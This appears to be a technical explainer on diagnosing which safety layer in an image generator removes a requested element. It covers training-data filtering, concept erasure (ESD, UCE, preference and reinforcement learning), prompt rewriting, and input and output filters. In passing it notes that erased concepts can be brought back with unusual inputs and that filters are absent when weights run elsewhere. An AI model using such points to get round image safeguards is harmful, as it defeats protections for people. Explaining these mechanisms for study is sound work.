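# How to tell which safety layer causes an omission in an image generator

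## The stages at which an image generator can leave something out

A text-to-image generator is software that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images and Midjourney are commercial examples. Stable Diffusion is open, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. All such systems sometimes produce an omission, which means the user receives a picture that lacks something they asked for, or no picture at all.

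Developers can deliberately make an image generator omit something by removing pictures of it from the training data, training the finished model to stop drawing it, or adding checks around the model that rewrite or stop requests. Other omissions are mistakes. Users often cannot tell from the result which of these caused an omission. The cause matters because a check around the model no longer applies when someone runs the weights elsewhere without it, while a gap in what the model learned remains. The cause also determines whether a developer who wants to restore the missing thing needs to retrain a network or change a line in a filter.

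### One prompt, start to finish

Suppose a user types "A street market on a rainy evening, a fruit stall with no awning, only a red umbrella, and a cat asleep beside a crate of blood oranges" and gets a picture with no umbrella.

An input filter first checks the text prompt (or an uploaded image) before generation. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes a general layout for these systems with four places for a filter: on the raw prompt, after an optional rewriting step, on the encoded text, and on the finished image. The simplest filters reject any prompt that contains a listed word. If the list included "blood", the filter would reject this prompt because it mentions blood oranges. More elaborate filters convert the text to vectors (lists of numbers) and measure how close it is to known sensitive content. A filter can reject the prompt or trigger a change to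 it.

Prompt revision may come next, in which a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. According to Villa and colleagues, the language model in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 expands the prompt because fuller descriptions give better pictures, and the service returns the revised text with the image. The language model can drop the umbrella by accident during this expansion, or because of its instructions. *SPOT* (2026) describes a research system in which a language model replaces only the risky parts of a prompt. One set of its instructions goes well beyond safety and requires a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene" fit for very young children. A model following those instructions might remove the rain from a rainy evening, and the umbrella would probably go with it.

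The text encoder then turns the prompt into the vectors that condition the image model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, according to *SafeGuider* (2025), it produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), up to a maximum of 77 tokens. Words beyond the limit never reach the image model. If a reviser expands a short prompt past that limit, the end of the revised prompt could be lost. Even within the limit, the vectors may not make clear which noun "red" or "no" applies to.

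The denoiser is a network that uses these vectors to turn random noise into a picture over many steps. An output filter then checks the picture before the user sees it. The filter is usually an image classifier, though Villa and colleagues note that some versions use both the prompt and the image. If the filter flags the picture, the user receives nothing, even though the picture may have included the umbrella.

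### Diffusion and guidance

To train a diffusion model, engineers take a captioned picture, mix in random noise, and adjust the network until it can predict that noise from the mixture and the caption. They minimize the squared error ‖e(z, c) − ε‖², where z is the noisy picture, c is the caption, ε is the added noise, and e(z, c) is the network's prediction of that noise.

To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise, has the denoiser predict the noise in it, subtracts a little of that prediction, and repeats. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that removing all the noise at once is too hard, so the system does it in many small steps. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 50 steps in the experiments they report in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. Many current systems work on a compressed form of the picture, the latent, and a decoder turns the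 final latent into pixels. Newer "flow" models predict a direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself, but they also start from noise and proceed step by step, with the encoded prompt as a condition.

Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthens the pull of the prompt at some cost in variety. During training they drop the caption from a random share of the examples, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At every step of generation the system makes both predictions and combines them:

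e = e(no prompt) + w[e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and w scales it. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the result is the plain prediction with the prompt, and larger values are meant to overshoot that prediction. Schramowski and colleagues give a typical range of up to 20, and Li and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion at 7.5. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w)e(prompt) − w·e(no prompt), so their w is smaller by one.

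Different causes can produce the same picture because the words "red umbrella" affect it only through the bracket in the formula. If the prediction with those words in the prompt hardly differs from the prediction without them, guidance multiplies a difference close to zero by 7.5, and the denoiser produces a plausible wet market with no umbrella. The difference can be this small because the training pictures contained no umbrellas, because later training removed the difference, or because the encoder's vectors only weakly represented the umbrella. Several suppression methods act on one of the formula's terms, some by retraining the network that makes the predictions and others by changing the sum while the picture forms.

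### Generators inside a chat model

In some products the image generator is part of the chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded natively in GPT-4o, the company's chat model at the time. According to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, OpenAI has said that the model is autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, as a language model produces a sentence, and each piece depends on the text and the pieces before it. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* adds that the company trained the model jointly on images and text and then applied "aggressive post-training", and that the model can build on earlier turns of the conversation.

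When the generator is built into a chat model, one network may do the work of the reviser, encoder and denoiser, which makes these stages hard to separate. A remark ten messages back can influence whether the umbrella appears, and the chat model can also decline the request in words. There are still filters around the built-in generator. When OpenAI (2025) tested this system's safeguards, it measured the effect of prompt blocking and output blocking separately from that of the chat model's refusals.

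### What earlier stages leave behind

Data filtering removes selected images or captions before training starts, and it leaves no component in the product. Its only trace is a gap in what the model learned. Choices with no safety purpose leave the same kind of gap. Schramowski and colleagues report that the makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on more than 2.32 billion English image–text pairs, without excluding the material that the dataset's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate, and then trained it further on high-resolution pictures and on pictures with high aesthetic scores. Selecting pictures this way makes an object that appears mostly in dull snapshots rarer in the training data, even though nobody meant to suppress it.

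An image generator may still be able to draw something after every picture of it has been removed from the training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which the rate of unsafe generation fell no lower than 16.6%, even with every unsafe image removed from the training set. A model may assemble a thing from related material, so evidence that the thing was absent from the data is not enough to show that the model never learned to draw it.

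Pre-training uses the chosen data to set the model's weights. Safety fine-tuning then trains the model further to make unwanted outputs less likely. When it targets a single named concept, or edits the weights directly to remove one, it is usually called concept erasure. Safety fine-tuning changes the weights that pre-training produced and, like data filtering, needs no extra component when the model runs. The ability to draw the concept may remain in the weights even though ordinary prompts no longer bring it out, and researchers may call this residual knowledge.

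Filters are different because they are code, often with small networks of their own, that runs beside the generator. Stable Diffusion's standard software includes an image classifier that withholds pictures it flags as sexual. Schramowski and colleagues took prompts whose pictures they knew this classifier would withhold and tried them on lexica.art, an image-generation website. The site returned the pictures, apparently without restriction. The omission therefore depended on whether a given website kept the classifier switched on.

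The table lists the candidate causes. They are distinct mechanisms, except that the first two have no sharp boundary between them. More than one can operate in the same system.

| Cause | What happens to the requested element | When it arises | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Training supplied no usable examples, through filtering or by chance | Data selection | Image model's weights |
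| Learned poorly | Examples were so rare that the element appears unreliably or in distorted form | Data selection and pre-training | Image model's weights |
| Suppressed in the weights | The model could draw it until further training or editing turned ordinary prompts away from it | Safety fine-tuning | Image model's weights |
| Lost in the text encoder | The vectors that reach the denoiser no longer carry it | Encoder training, or a length limit at runtime | Text encoder |
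| Rewritten | A language model deletes or replaces the words for it | Runtime | Reviser and its instructions |
| Steered away | Code alters the vectors or the denoiser's predictions during the run | Runtime | Code acting on the model's internals |
| Blocked before generation | An input filter stops the whole request | Runtime | Input filter |
| Blocked after generation | An output filter withholds the finished picture | Runtime | Output filter |

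### Refusals, blocks and substitutions

A block is a runtime decision, made before or after generation, to return no image. It removes the cat and the oranges along with the umbrella, so the user can't tell from the block alone which element triggered it. A refusal occurs when a language model in the system declines the request because of its training. A block and a refusal can look identical to the user. Villa and colleagues describe a filter that detects when the prompt reviser has refused and returns an error instead of the reviser's response. They add that language models' outputs vary, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time.

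Developers do not always distinguish refusals from blocks in the same way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* uses "upstream refusals" for policy checks that a language model runs before the request goes to the image model. Under the definition above, such a check is an input filter and its result is a block.

In a substitution, the user receives an image with something else in place of the requested element. Safety layers can do this deliberately. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the system's "thinking" mode to turn requests that would break its rules into safe ones. A substitution can also be accidental. If the fruit stall has a striped awning instead of the requested umbrella, the picture looks complete, and the user has to compare it with the prompt to notice what is missing.

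### Failures that have nothing to do with safety

The awning is probably an accident, because image generators handle negation badly. Villa and colleagues found that negated phrases exposed discrepancies in DALL·E 3 between the language model's understanding of a prompt and the representation from CLIP, the text encoder. A language model can work out that "no awning" means a stall without one, but the encoded phrase may still strongly represent an awning. The denoiser then draws the awning over the space the umbrella was meant to cover.

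Image generators also often leave things out when a prompt asks for too many details. The market scene asks for weather, a time of day, a stall, an umbrella of a given colour, a cat in a given posture and a particular fruit, and the model can drop any of these or merge it with a neighbouring detail. OpenAI's Images 2.6 lets programmers set how much the model plans a scene before drawing it, and Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that the higher settings suit images with many elements or constraints.

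An image generator can also leave something out by chance. Each run of a diffusion model starts from fresh noise, so an umbrella that is missing from one picture may appear in the next four. A single omission is therefore weak evidence of any particular cause.

### Why "at runtime" does not mean "outside the model"

It would be convenient if everything done before deployment sat inside the model and everything done at runtime sat outside it. An investigator could then run the bare weights and blame whatever was still missing on training. The method in *Safe Latent Diffusion* already breaks that scheme. Schramowski and colleagues leave the weights alone and add a term to the guidance formula:

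e = e(no prompt) + w[e(prompt) − e(no prompt) − γ]

To compute the term γ, the same denoiser makes a further prediction, this time for a text S that lists unwanted concepts. γ is a scaled version of e(S) − e(no prompt), the direction in which S would pull the picture. The scaling is zero wherever the user's prompt is not leading toward S, so most of the picture stays the same. The system can also leave γ out of the first steps, which keeps the overall composition and changes only details. S is ordinary text that the operator can edit. If someone added "umbrella" to S, umbrellas would tend to fade out of the pictures even though the model can draw them well. The omission would come from a runtime setting that acts inside the denoiser's computation.

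A safety layer can also edit the text encoder's output. Alibaba AAIG's *InGuard* (2026) contrasts "outer" guardrails, which check the prompt and the finished image, with an "inner" one that works on the model's representations and leaves its weights unchanged. Its list of controlled content includes five cartoon characters, among them SpongeBob SquarePants. When a small classifier detects him in the encoded prompt, the system finds the words that seem responsible and removes the part of their vectors that points in the direction of his name in English or Chinese. A blending factor between 0 and 1 sets how much of the altered vector replaces the original. The denoiser then draws the rest of the scene, without SpongeBob if the method works. Partway through denoising, a second classifier inspects an estimate of the final picture and can stop the run if he appears anyway. The same request to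 the same weights can therefore result in either a substitution or a block.

*InGuard*'s classifier assigns at most one controlled character to each prompt. If a prompt names two, the alteration might remove one and leave the other, and a user would probably mistake the omission for an ordinary failure caused by a crowded prompt.

A block can also happen partway through generation. The detector that Li and colleagues built reads the difference between the network's internal activity with the prompt and without it, which is the internal counterpart of the bracket in the guidance formula. It takes readings at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and makes one decision after step 15. The generator's weights stay frozen, but the detector depends so closely on the generator's internals that Li and colleagues fit a new one for each generator and each unwanted concept. In their main comparison, they set every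 detector to flag 5% of harmless test prompts. A service that used this setting would refuse about one in twenty harmless requests of that kind because of the detector, not the generator's weights.

These detectors are trained models too, which further blurs the line between omissions that come from training and those that come from runtime checks. The input filter in *SafeGuider* is a small classifier trained on the text encoder's output for prompts labeled safe or unsafe. If "blood" appeared in its training prompts only alongside injuries, the filter may well block a prompt for a crate of blood oranges. The omission would happen at runtime, in a component outside the image model, but its cause would be a gap in the filter's training data.

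*NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) applies prompt tuning to image safety. Prompt tuning adjusts a small set of parameters instead of retraining the whole model. Developers fit these parameters in advance, and the system applies them at runtime without changing the generator's weights. OpenAI's thinking mode is harder to classify. The company describes what it did as training, so the change is in some network's weights, but that network learned to transform the request. The phrase "safety training" in a developer's document therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the part of the system that draws has lost any ability.

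## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning suppress a concept

Developers can suppress a concept in a trained model by training the denoiser to match new predictions, editing selected weights directly, or training the model to favour pictures without the concept. The method affects what appears in place of the concept and how much of the model's ability to draw it survives.

### Training the denoiser to predict away from a concept

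Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a form of concept erasure that needs no pictures, only a short text naming the concept c. They want a new model that produces each picture x with probability

P_new(x) ∝ P_orig(x) / P_orig(c | x)^η

Here P_orig(c | x) measures how strongly the original model associates the picture with the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. A picture that plainly shows an umbrella has a high P_orig(umbrella | x), so the division makes the picture less likely.

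The denoiser does not output these probabilities, so the goal has to be translated. Bayes' rule replaces P(c | x) with P(x | c)P(c)/P(x). Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the products into sums, and the denoiser's noise predictions can stand in for the gradients. The result is a target for the new model's prediction:

e_new(c) ← e_orig(no prompt) − η[e_orig(c) − e_orig(no prompt)]

The bracketed term is the same as in classifier-free guidance, but ESD subtracts a multiple of it instead of adding one. Unlike *Safe Latent Diffusion*, ESD trains the subtraction into the weights.

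Training uses two copies of the denoiser, one trainable and one frozen. The trainable copy partly denoises a picture for the prompt "umbrella". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the word and once without. The program combines these two predictions into a target and adjusts the trainable copy to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the target. Gandikota and colleagues did this for 1,000 steps.

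With η = 1, the target is as far from the no-prompt prediction as the original prediction, but on the opposite side. Users normally apply guidance as well. If training has left the no-prompt prediction unchanged, a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies the reversed difference by 7.5, which pushes the picture strongly away from umbrellas.

The effect also depends on which weights change. The prompt acts on the picture through the denoiser's cross-attention layers. The variant ESD-x retrains only those layers, and ESD-u retrains the others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, it disappeared mainly when the prompt named him. With ESD-u, aspects of his style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles. Erasing umbrellas with ESD-u might therefore remove them from a rainy crowd scene even if the prompt never mentioned them.

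In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) brought many erased concepts back with unusual inputs. This contradicts Gandikota and colleagues' claim that the removal is permanent and that a user with access to the weights could not circumvent it. The published form of ESD also does not work with every current generator. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) found it incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model, because ESD relies on a fixed noise schedule.

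### Editing the weights that connect words to the picture

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new weights in a single calculation instead of training them step by step. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) applies it to two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One matrix turns the encoded word into a "key", which determines where in the picture the word has influence. The other turns it into a "value", which carries the content the word adds there.

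Suppose W_old is one of these matrices, E is the set of concepts to edit and P is the set to preserve. For each concept c_i in E, the editor chooses a target output v_i*. UCE then looks for the matrix W that minimizes

Σ over E of ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum moves the edited words to their new outputs, and the second holds the preserved words where they were. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

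W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation takes less than a minute. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes the objective as including an extra term that guarantees the inverse exists, and presents a successor that produces a sparse matrix through repeated updates.

To erase an artist's name, Gandikota and colleagues set the target to the output for a different concept, such as "art". To moderate a concept, they set it to the output for an empty prompt. A developer could give "umbrella" the original keys and values for "awning". The denoiser would then process the market stall prompt as if the user had asked for an awning, and its other layers would be unchanged.

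Erasing hundreds of concepts from a model also damages its ability to depict others, so an object can go missing even though nobody chose to remove it. Gandikota and colleagues erased varying numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 while preserving the rest, then measured how well the model's images matched ordinary captions. The score was 31.3 for the original model, 30.1 after 100 erasures, and 21.1 after 500.

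According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. An investigator who suspects a UCE edit in a newer system would first need to know whether the system has these projections.

### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training objective and raises the denoiser's error on pictures of the unwanted concept:

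maximize ‖e(z, c) − ε‖², over noisy pictures z of the concept c

The model becomes worse at removing noise from umbrella pictures, so it is less likely to produce them. But the squared error has no upper limit, and continued training damages everything else the network does. Lu and colleagues generated 500 pictures of each concept with the original model and stopped training after 60 steps for most concepts, but after 10 for garbage trucks and English springer spaniels.

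A task vector takes a detour. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference is the task vector, and the developer moves the original model the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_orig − α(θ_tuned − θ_orig)

Here θ stands for the weights and α for the size of the move. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.52, Lu and colleagues' α of 1.75 would set it to 0.465. The assumption is that reversing the changes that strengthen a concept will weaken it.

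With ordinary prompts, all these methods look successful. Using an image classifier, Lu and colleagues found the erased concept in 4.4% of pictures after UCE, 3.6% after ESD-x, 2.2% after task vectors and 0.6% after gradient ascent. The methods differed much more in their side effects. For concepts that should have survived, the classifier recognized the concept in 75.0% of pictures after UCE, but only 60.4% after task vectors and 52.2% after gradient ascent.

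### Learning from pairs of pictures

Preference training shows the model two pictures for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), developed for language models, adjusts the model to favour the preferred output without training a separate scoring model. Its image version, Diffusion-DPO, uses the denoiser's error as a stand-in for how likely the model is to produce each picture.

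Let L(x) be the trained model's error when it predicts the noise added to picture x, and L_ref(x) the error of a frozen copy of the original. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, give the loss as

−log σ(−β{[L(x⁺) − L_ref(x⁺)] − [L(x⁻) − L_ref(x⁻)]})

where x⁺ is the preferred picture, x⁻ is the rejected one and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both models are identical, so the expression in braces is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls when the model's error on the preferred picture drops relative to its error on the rejected one. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same loss in a safety application, with extra factors for the number of denoising steps and the weight of each step.

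Safety training favors the safe picture even when the prompt asks for a harmful one. Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts containing harmful concepts, then rewrite each prompt to remove the concept and change as little else as possible. They had the image generator draw a picture from each version, then trained it to prefer the safe picture over the harmful one under both prompts. Training on the harmful prompt teaches the generator to leave out part of what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues included the safe prompt to limit the damage, since rewarding pictures that ignore the prompt could weaken the model generally.

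To suppress umbrellas, the method would pair an image of the market containing a red umbrella with a nearly identical image without one. If training worked as intended, the generator would omit the umbrella and leave the rest of the scene intact.

*AlignGuard* covers 723 concepts in seven categories. It trains a separate LoRA adapter, a set of small add-on matrices, for each category and then merges the adapters into one. An operator can keep a LoRA adapter separate from the generator or add it permanently to the generator's weights.

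The loss depends only on the difference between the errors on the preferred and rejected pictures, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at both. For example, it falls if the error rises by 0.01 on the preferred picture and by 0.03 on the rejected one. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that standard Diffusion-DPO can worsen both errors, and it scales down the part of the update that comes from the rejected picture. Without such a correction, an umbrella could disappear along with some of the stall around it.

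### Denoising as a sequence of actions

In reinforcement learning the model generates its own pictures, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. The usual objective is

expected reward − β × divergence from the original model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) includes it because a model trained on reward alone may exploit the reward function and lose earlier skills. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

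The reward arrives only when the picture is complete, after dozens of denoising steps, and the probability of the finished picture is too hard to calculate. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) solve this by treating each step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner picture. The denoiser defines a bell-shaped probability distribution over that choice, so the probability of each step is easy to compute.

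The update then follows the gradient of

(reward of the finished picture) × Σ over steps of log p(next picture | current picture, prompt)

If a finished market scene scores well, training makes each step that led to it slightly more likely. Flow models need an adjustment first, because their standard sampler is deterministic after the initial noise and so offers no choice of action. Flow-GRPO, which *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes, adds randomness to each step.

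Flow-GRPO also compares pictures within a group, subtracting the group's average reward from each picture's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is −1 for a picture with an umbrella and 0 for one without, a group of ten with two umbrella pictures has an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Each umbrella picture therefore scores −2 and each of the others +0.5, and training makes the steps that led to the umbrella pictures less likely.

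Black et al. and Fan et al. rewarded qualities such as attractive pictures and a good match to the prompt, and were not trying to suppress anything. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes how the same method can improve safety by giving unsafe images a low reward. Work on removing specific concepts this way is recent. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in flow models as a reward problem, and *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to unlearning in diffusion models.

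A safety reward requires a reliable way to recognize the concept. *EraseFlow* (2025) identifies the lack of reliable reward models for arbitrary visual concepts as a central obstacle. Its method uses no external reward and trains on whole denoising trajectories.

### Why the ideal result is a low rate and not zero

The objective with the divergence penalty has an exact solution if the model can represent any distribution and training is perfect. Suppose a prompt for a rainy street market yields an umbrella in 20% of the original model's pictures. The reward is −1 for an umbrella and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.2. If q is the rate after training, and the penalty changes nothing else, the objective is

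−q − β[q log(q/0.2) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.8)]

Setting its slope to zero gives the new odds of an umbrella:

q/(1 − q) = (0.2/0.8) × exp(−1/β)

With β = 0.2, the last factor is exp(−5), about 0.0067. The odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.0017, so the rate falls to about 0.17%, or one picture in 600.

The general form of the solution is

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where p_ref is the original model's distribution and r is the reward. DPO has the same ideal solution. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) gives the reward implicit in DPO as β times the logarithm of p*/p_ref, plus a constant, and rearranging that expression yields this formula.

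The exponential is never zero, so every picture the original model could draw remains possible. In the example, the probability of every picture with an umbrella shrinks by the same factor, so if red umbrellas were twice as common as black ones before training, they still are afterwards. A model that matched this solution would still be able to draw the full range of umbrellas, so the theory predicts residual knowledge. But if data filtering had left the original model with no chance of drawing an umbrella, p_ref would be zero for those pictures and no reward could change that.

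The original rate matters as much as β. The table applies the same formula, with a penalty of 1, to prompts that draw out the concept to different degrees.

| Rate in the original model | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.17% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.67% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 93% | 40% | 0.45% |

A setting that nearly eliminates incidental umbrellas would still produce one 40% of the time when the prompt asks for it so directly that the original model almost always complied. A developer who wanted to suppress requested umbrellas too would need a larger penalty or a smaller β.

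George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, reach a solution of the same form from a different starting point. They look for the smallest change to the original distribution that keeps the average evidence of the concept below a limit. They measure that evidence with CLIP, which scores how closely a picture matches phrases such as "a photo of Pikachu", and they don't penalize scores below a threshold. Pictures without Pikachu therefore keep their original probabilities relative to each other.

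ESD's objective has no such threshold. Suppose the original model links one picture without umbrellas to the word "umbrella" with probability 0.01, and another with probability 0.001. With η = 1, ESD's formula increases the second picture's probability tenfold relative to the first's, although neither needed changing. This may help explain why, according to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to map erased concepts to completely unrelated ones.

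### Why a real network may differ from the ideal

The objective is only slightly higher at the optimal umbrella rate of 0.17% than at zero. In the example, it is −0.2000 for the original model, −0.0443 at the optimum and −0.0446 with no umbrellas. Training achieves nearly all of the possible improvement in either case, so small imperfections in training can determine whether a few umbrellas remain or none.

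Sampling is one such imperfection, because at a rate of 0.17%, about 98% of groups of ten pictures contain no umbrella. The pictures in such a group all receive the same reward, so comparing them does not suppress umbrellas further. Training may stall well before it reaches the ideal rate, especially for prompts it seldom samples.

Other approximations change the objective itself. Fan and colleagues cannot compute the divergence between finished pictures, so they penalize an upper bound on it, the sum of the divergences at each step. Black and colleagues' basic objective has no divergence penalty, and its ideal solution puts all probability on the pictures with the highest reward, which in the example would mean no umbrellas.

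Errors in the reward function also affect what training suppresses. If the reward relies on a detector that misses folded umbrellas, training won't directly penalize them, and if the detector mistakes awnings for umbrellas, training will suppress awnings as well. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that a learned reward is only a proxy for what people want and that training can exploit its flaws.

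A network also cannot adjust the probability of each picture separately, because the same weights serve many concepts. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, argue that this is why removing unsafe content from a bedroom scene can also damage how the bedroom is rendered. Their alternative, SafePatch, freezes the generator's weights and adds the output of a separately trained module to each noise prediction. An operator can recover the original generator by removing the module.

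George and colleagues point out that training to maximize a single reward can also depart from the ideal solution by collapsing variety, so that the model returns a narrow set of safe pictures. The ideal solution would spread the share lost by umbrella pictures across all other market scenes in proportion to their existing shares, whereas a collapsed model might put the same striped awning in nearly every scene.

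These departures go in both directions, so the calculation can't give the rate for a particular model, but it is good reason to expect that some ability remains after this kind of training. Finding no umbrellas in a few hundred pictures doesn't show that the ability is gone, since at a rate of 0.17% a sample of 300 would contain none about 60% of the time.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

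When prompted for a concept, a model can produce a coherent picture of something else whether it has lost the concept or still has it but avoids it. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters. They propose two hypotheses about what erasure has done inside the model.

Guidance-based avoidance redirects the effect of the prompt. The word "umbrella" no longer steers the picture toward umbrellas, but the model may still be able to draw one if something else steers it there. Destruction-based removal leaves the word's effect intact but makes umbrella pictures themselves unlikely, so the model produces the nearest thing it can still draw well.

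The hypotheses predict different replacements. Destruction should produce a consistent substitute close to the original concept, perhaps a parasol or a canopy each time. Avoidance should produce varied pictures, more like those the model makes with no prompt, because the word no longer guides it.

Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of each erasure and generated 25 pictures per concept. They converted the pictures to vectors with CLIP and tracked how far the average vector moved from the original. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in line with the strength of the edit, and the pictures often settled on one alternative. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the distance levelled off and the replacements varied more. This fits the methods' training objectives, since gradient ascent directly worsens the model's handling of pictures of the concept, while ESD changes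 the model's prediction in response to the word for the concept.

Gradient ascent and task vectors also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which fits the idea of destruction. But Lu and colleagues do not treat the division between destruction and avoidance as absolute. They found that task vectors resembled destruction in some tests and avoidance in others, and they accept that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement. They tested ten kinds of object and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

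The tests did not cover preference training or reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. The ideal solution for those methods combines features of destruction and avoidance. The concept becomes less likely, as under destruction, but the model keeps the ability to draw it, as under avoidance. A real network could reach the same low rate by ignoring the word "umbrella", drawing umbrellas badly, or both.

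Fine-tuning the text encoder comes closest to pure avoidance. Kumar and colleagues trained an encoder to map offensive words to harmless words with similar spelling, so that pictures would no longer display the offensive text. Their method doesn't change the denoiser, which can still draw everything it could before when it receives the right vectors.

The replacement picture is weaker evidence when the developer has chosen the replacement. When Lu and colleagues ran UCE, they mapped the erased concept to an empty prompt. If a developer mapped "umbrella" to "awning" instead, an awning would appear consistently, and an observer might mistake it for the closest concept left after "umbrella" was destroyed. Diffusion-DPO with closely matched pairs could also give consistent results, since every preferred picture shows the same kind of scene without the umbrella. A prompt reviser that always makes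 the same substitution could do so too, without any change to the image model.

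## What developers disclose about their safety layers

A developer's documents can sometimes establish whether a product has a particular safety layer. For example, if a company states that a language model rewrites prompts, an investigator has to consider rewriting as a possible cause of an omission. Companies publish this information on safety pages, in model cards, which describe a single model, and in system cards, which describe a whole product, including its filters. These documents are often the only public evidence of data filtering, but the company decides what to disclose, and outsiders can rarely check its claims.

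The table compares six products. Four of the sources are from OpenAI: the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the addendum on GPT-4o, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, and the later card for Images 2.5. The other two are Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) on the FLUX.2 models and Ideogram's *Safety* on Ideogram 4. Both companies release the weights of these models.

| Product | Data filtering | Safety training of the generator | Prompt revision | Checks before generation | Checks after generation |
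|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o images (2025) | Not named | Not named | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Not named | Possibly, in thinking mode | Possibly, in thinking mode | Yes | Yes |
| Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Yes | Not named | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| FLUX.2 | Yes | Yes | Not named | Filters, stage unclear | Filters, stage unclear |
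| Ideogram 4 | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |

A layer listed as "not named" may still exist. OpenAI states that the safety stack for Images 2.5 has the same foundations as the one for 2.0, yet only the 2.5 card has a section on training data. OpenAI was already filtering training data for DALL·E 3 in 2023, so the company probably changed its reporting rather than its practice. OpenAI limits the GPT-4o document, which supplements an earlier card, to the "marginal risks" of the new image generator.

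### DALL·E 3 as an early example

OpenAI's 2023 DALL·E 3 system card describes individual mechanisms in more detail than the company's later cards. OpenAI removed the most explicit sexual and violent pictures and some hate symbols from the training data. Women appeared in a disproportionate share of the pictures that its earlier sexual-content filters caught, which biased the model against drawing women. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones, partly to reduce that bias. This is a rare case of a developer tracing an unintended omission to data filtering.

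At runtime, ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt for DALL·E 3, classifiers and blocklists could stop a request, and an image classifier checked the result. When ChatGPT rewrote a prompt, it also removed the names of public figures and described branded objects generically. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT changed a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele to one for "a political leader" playing it. An early version of the model sometimes drew public figures even when the prompt didn't name them, and OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and an output classifier. OpenAI mentions no attempt to remove public figures from the model's weights, so the model could probably still draw them.

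OpenAI also split one result by component, using 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image-generation component refused 29.0%, and 0.7% produced a public figure. The remaining 36.5% produced an image without one. In those cases, ChatGPT may have removed a name from the prompt, or the model may have produced a poor likeness. The prompt also may not have called for a public figure, since OpenAI notes that these prompts were less explicit than its synthetic ones.

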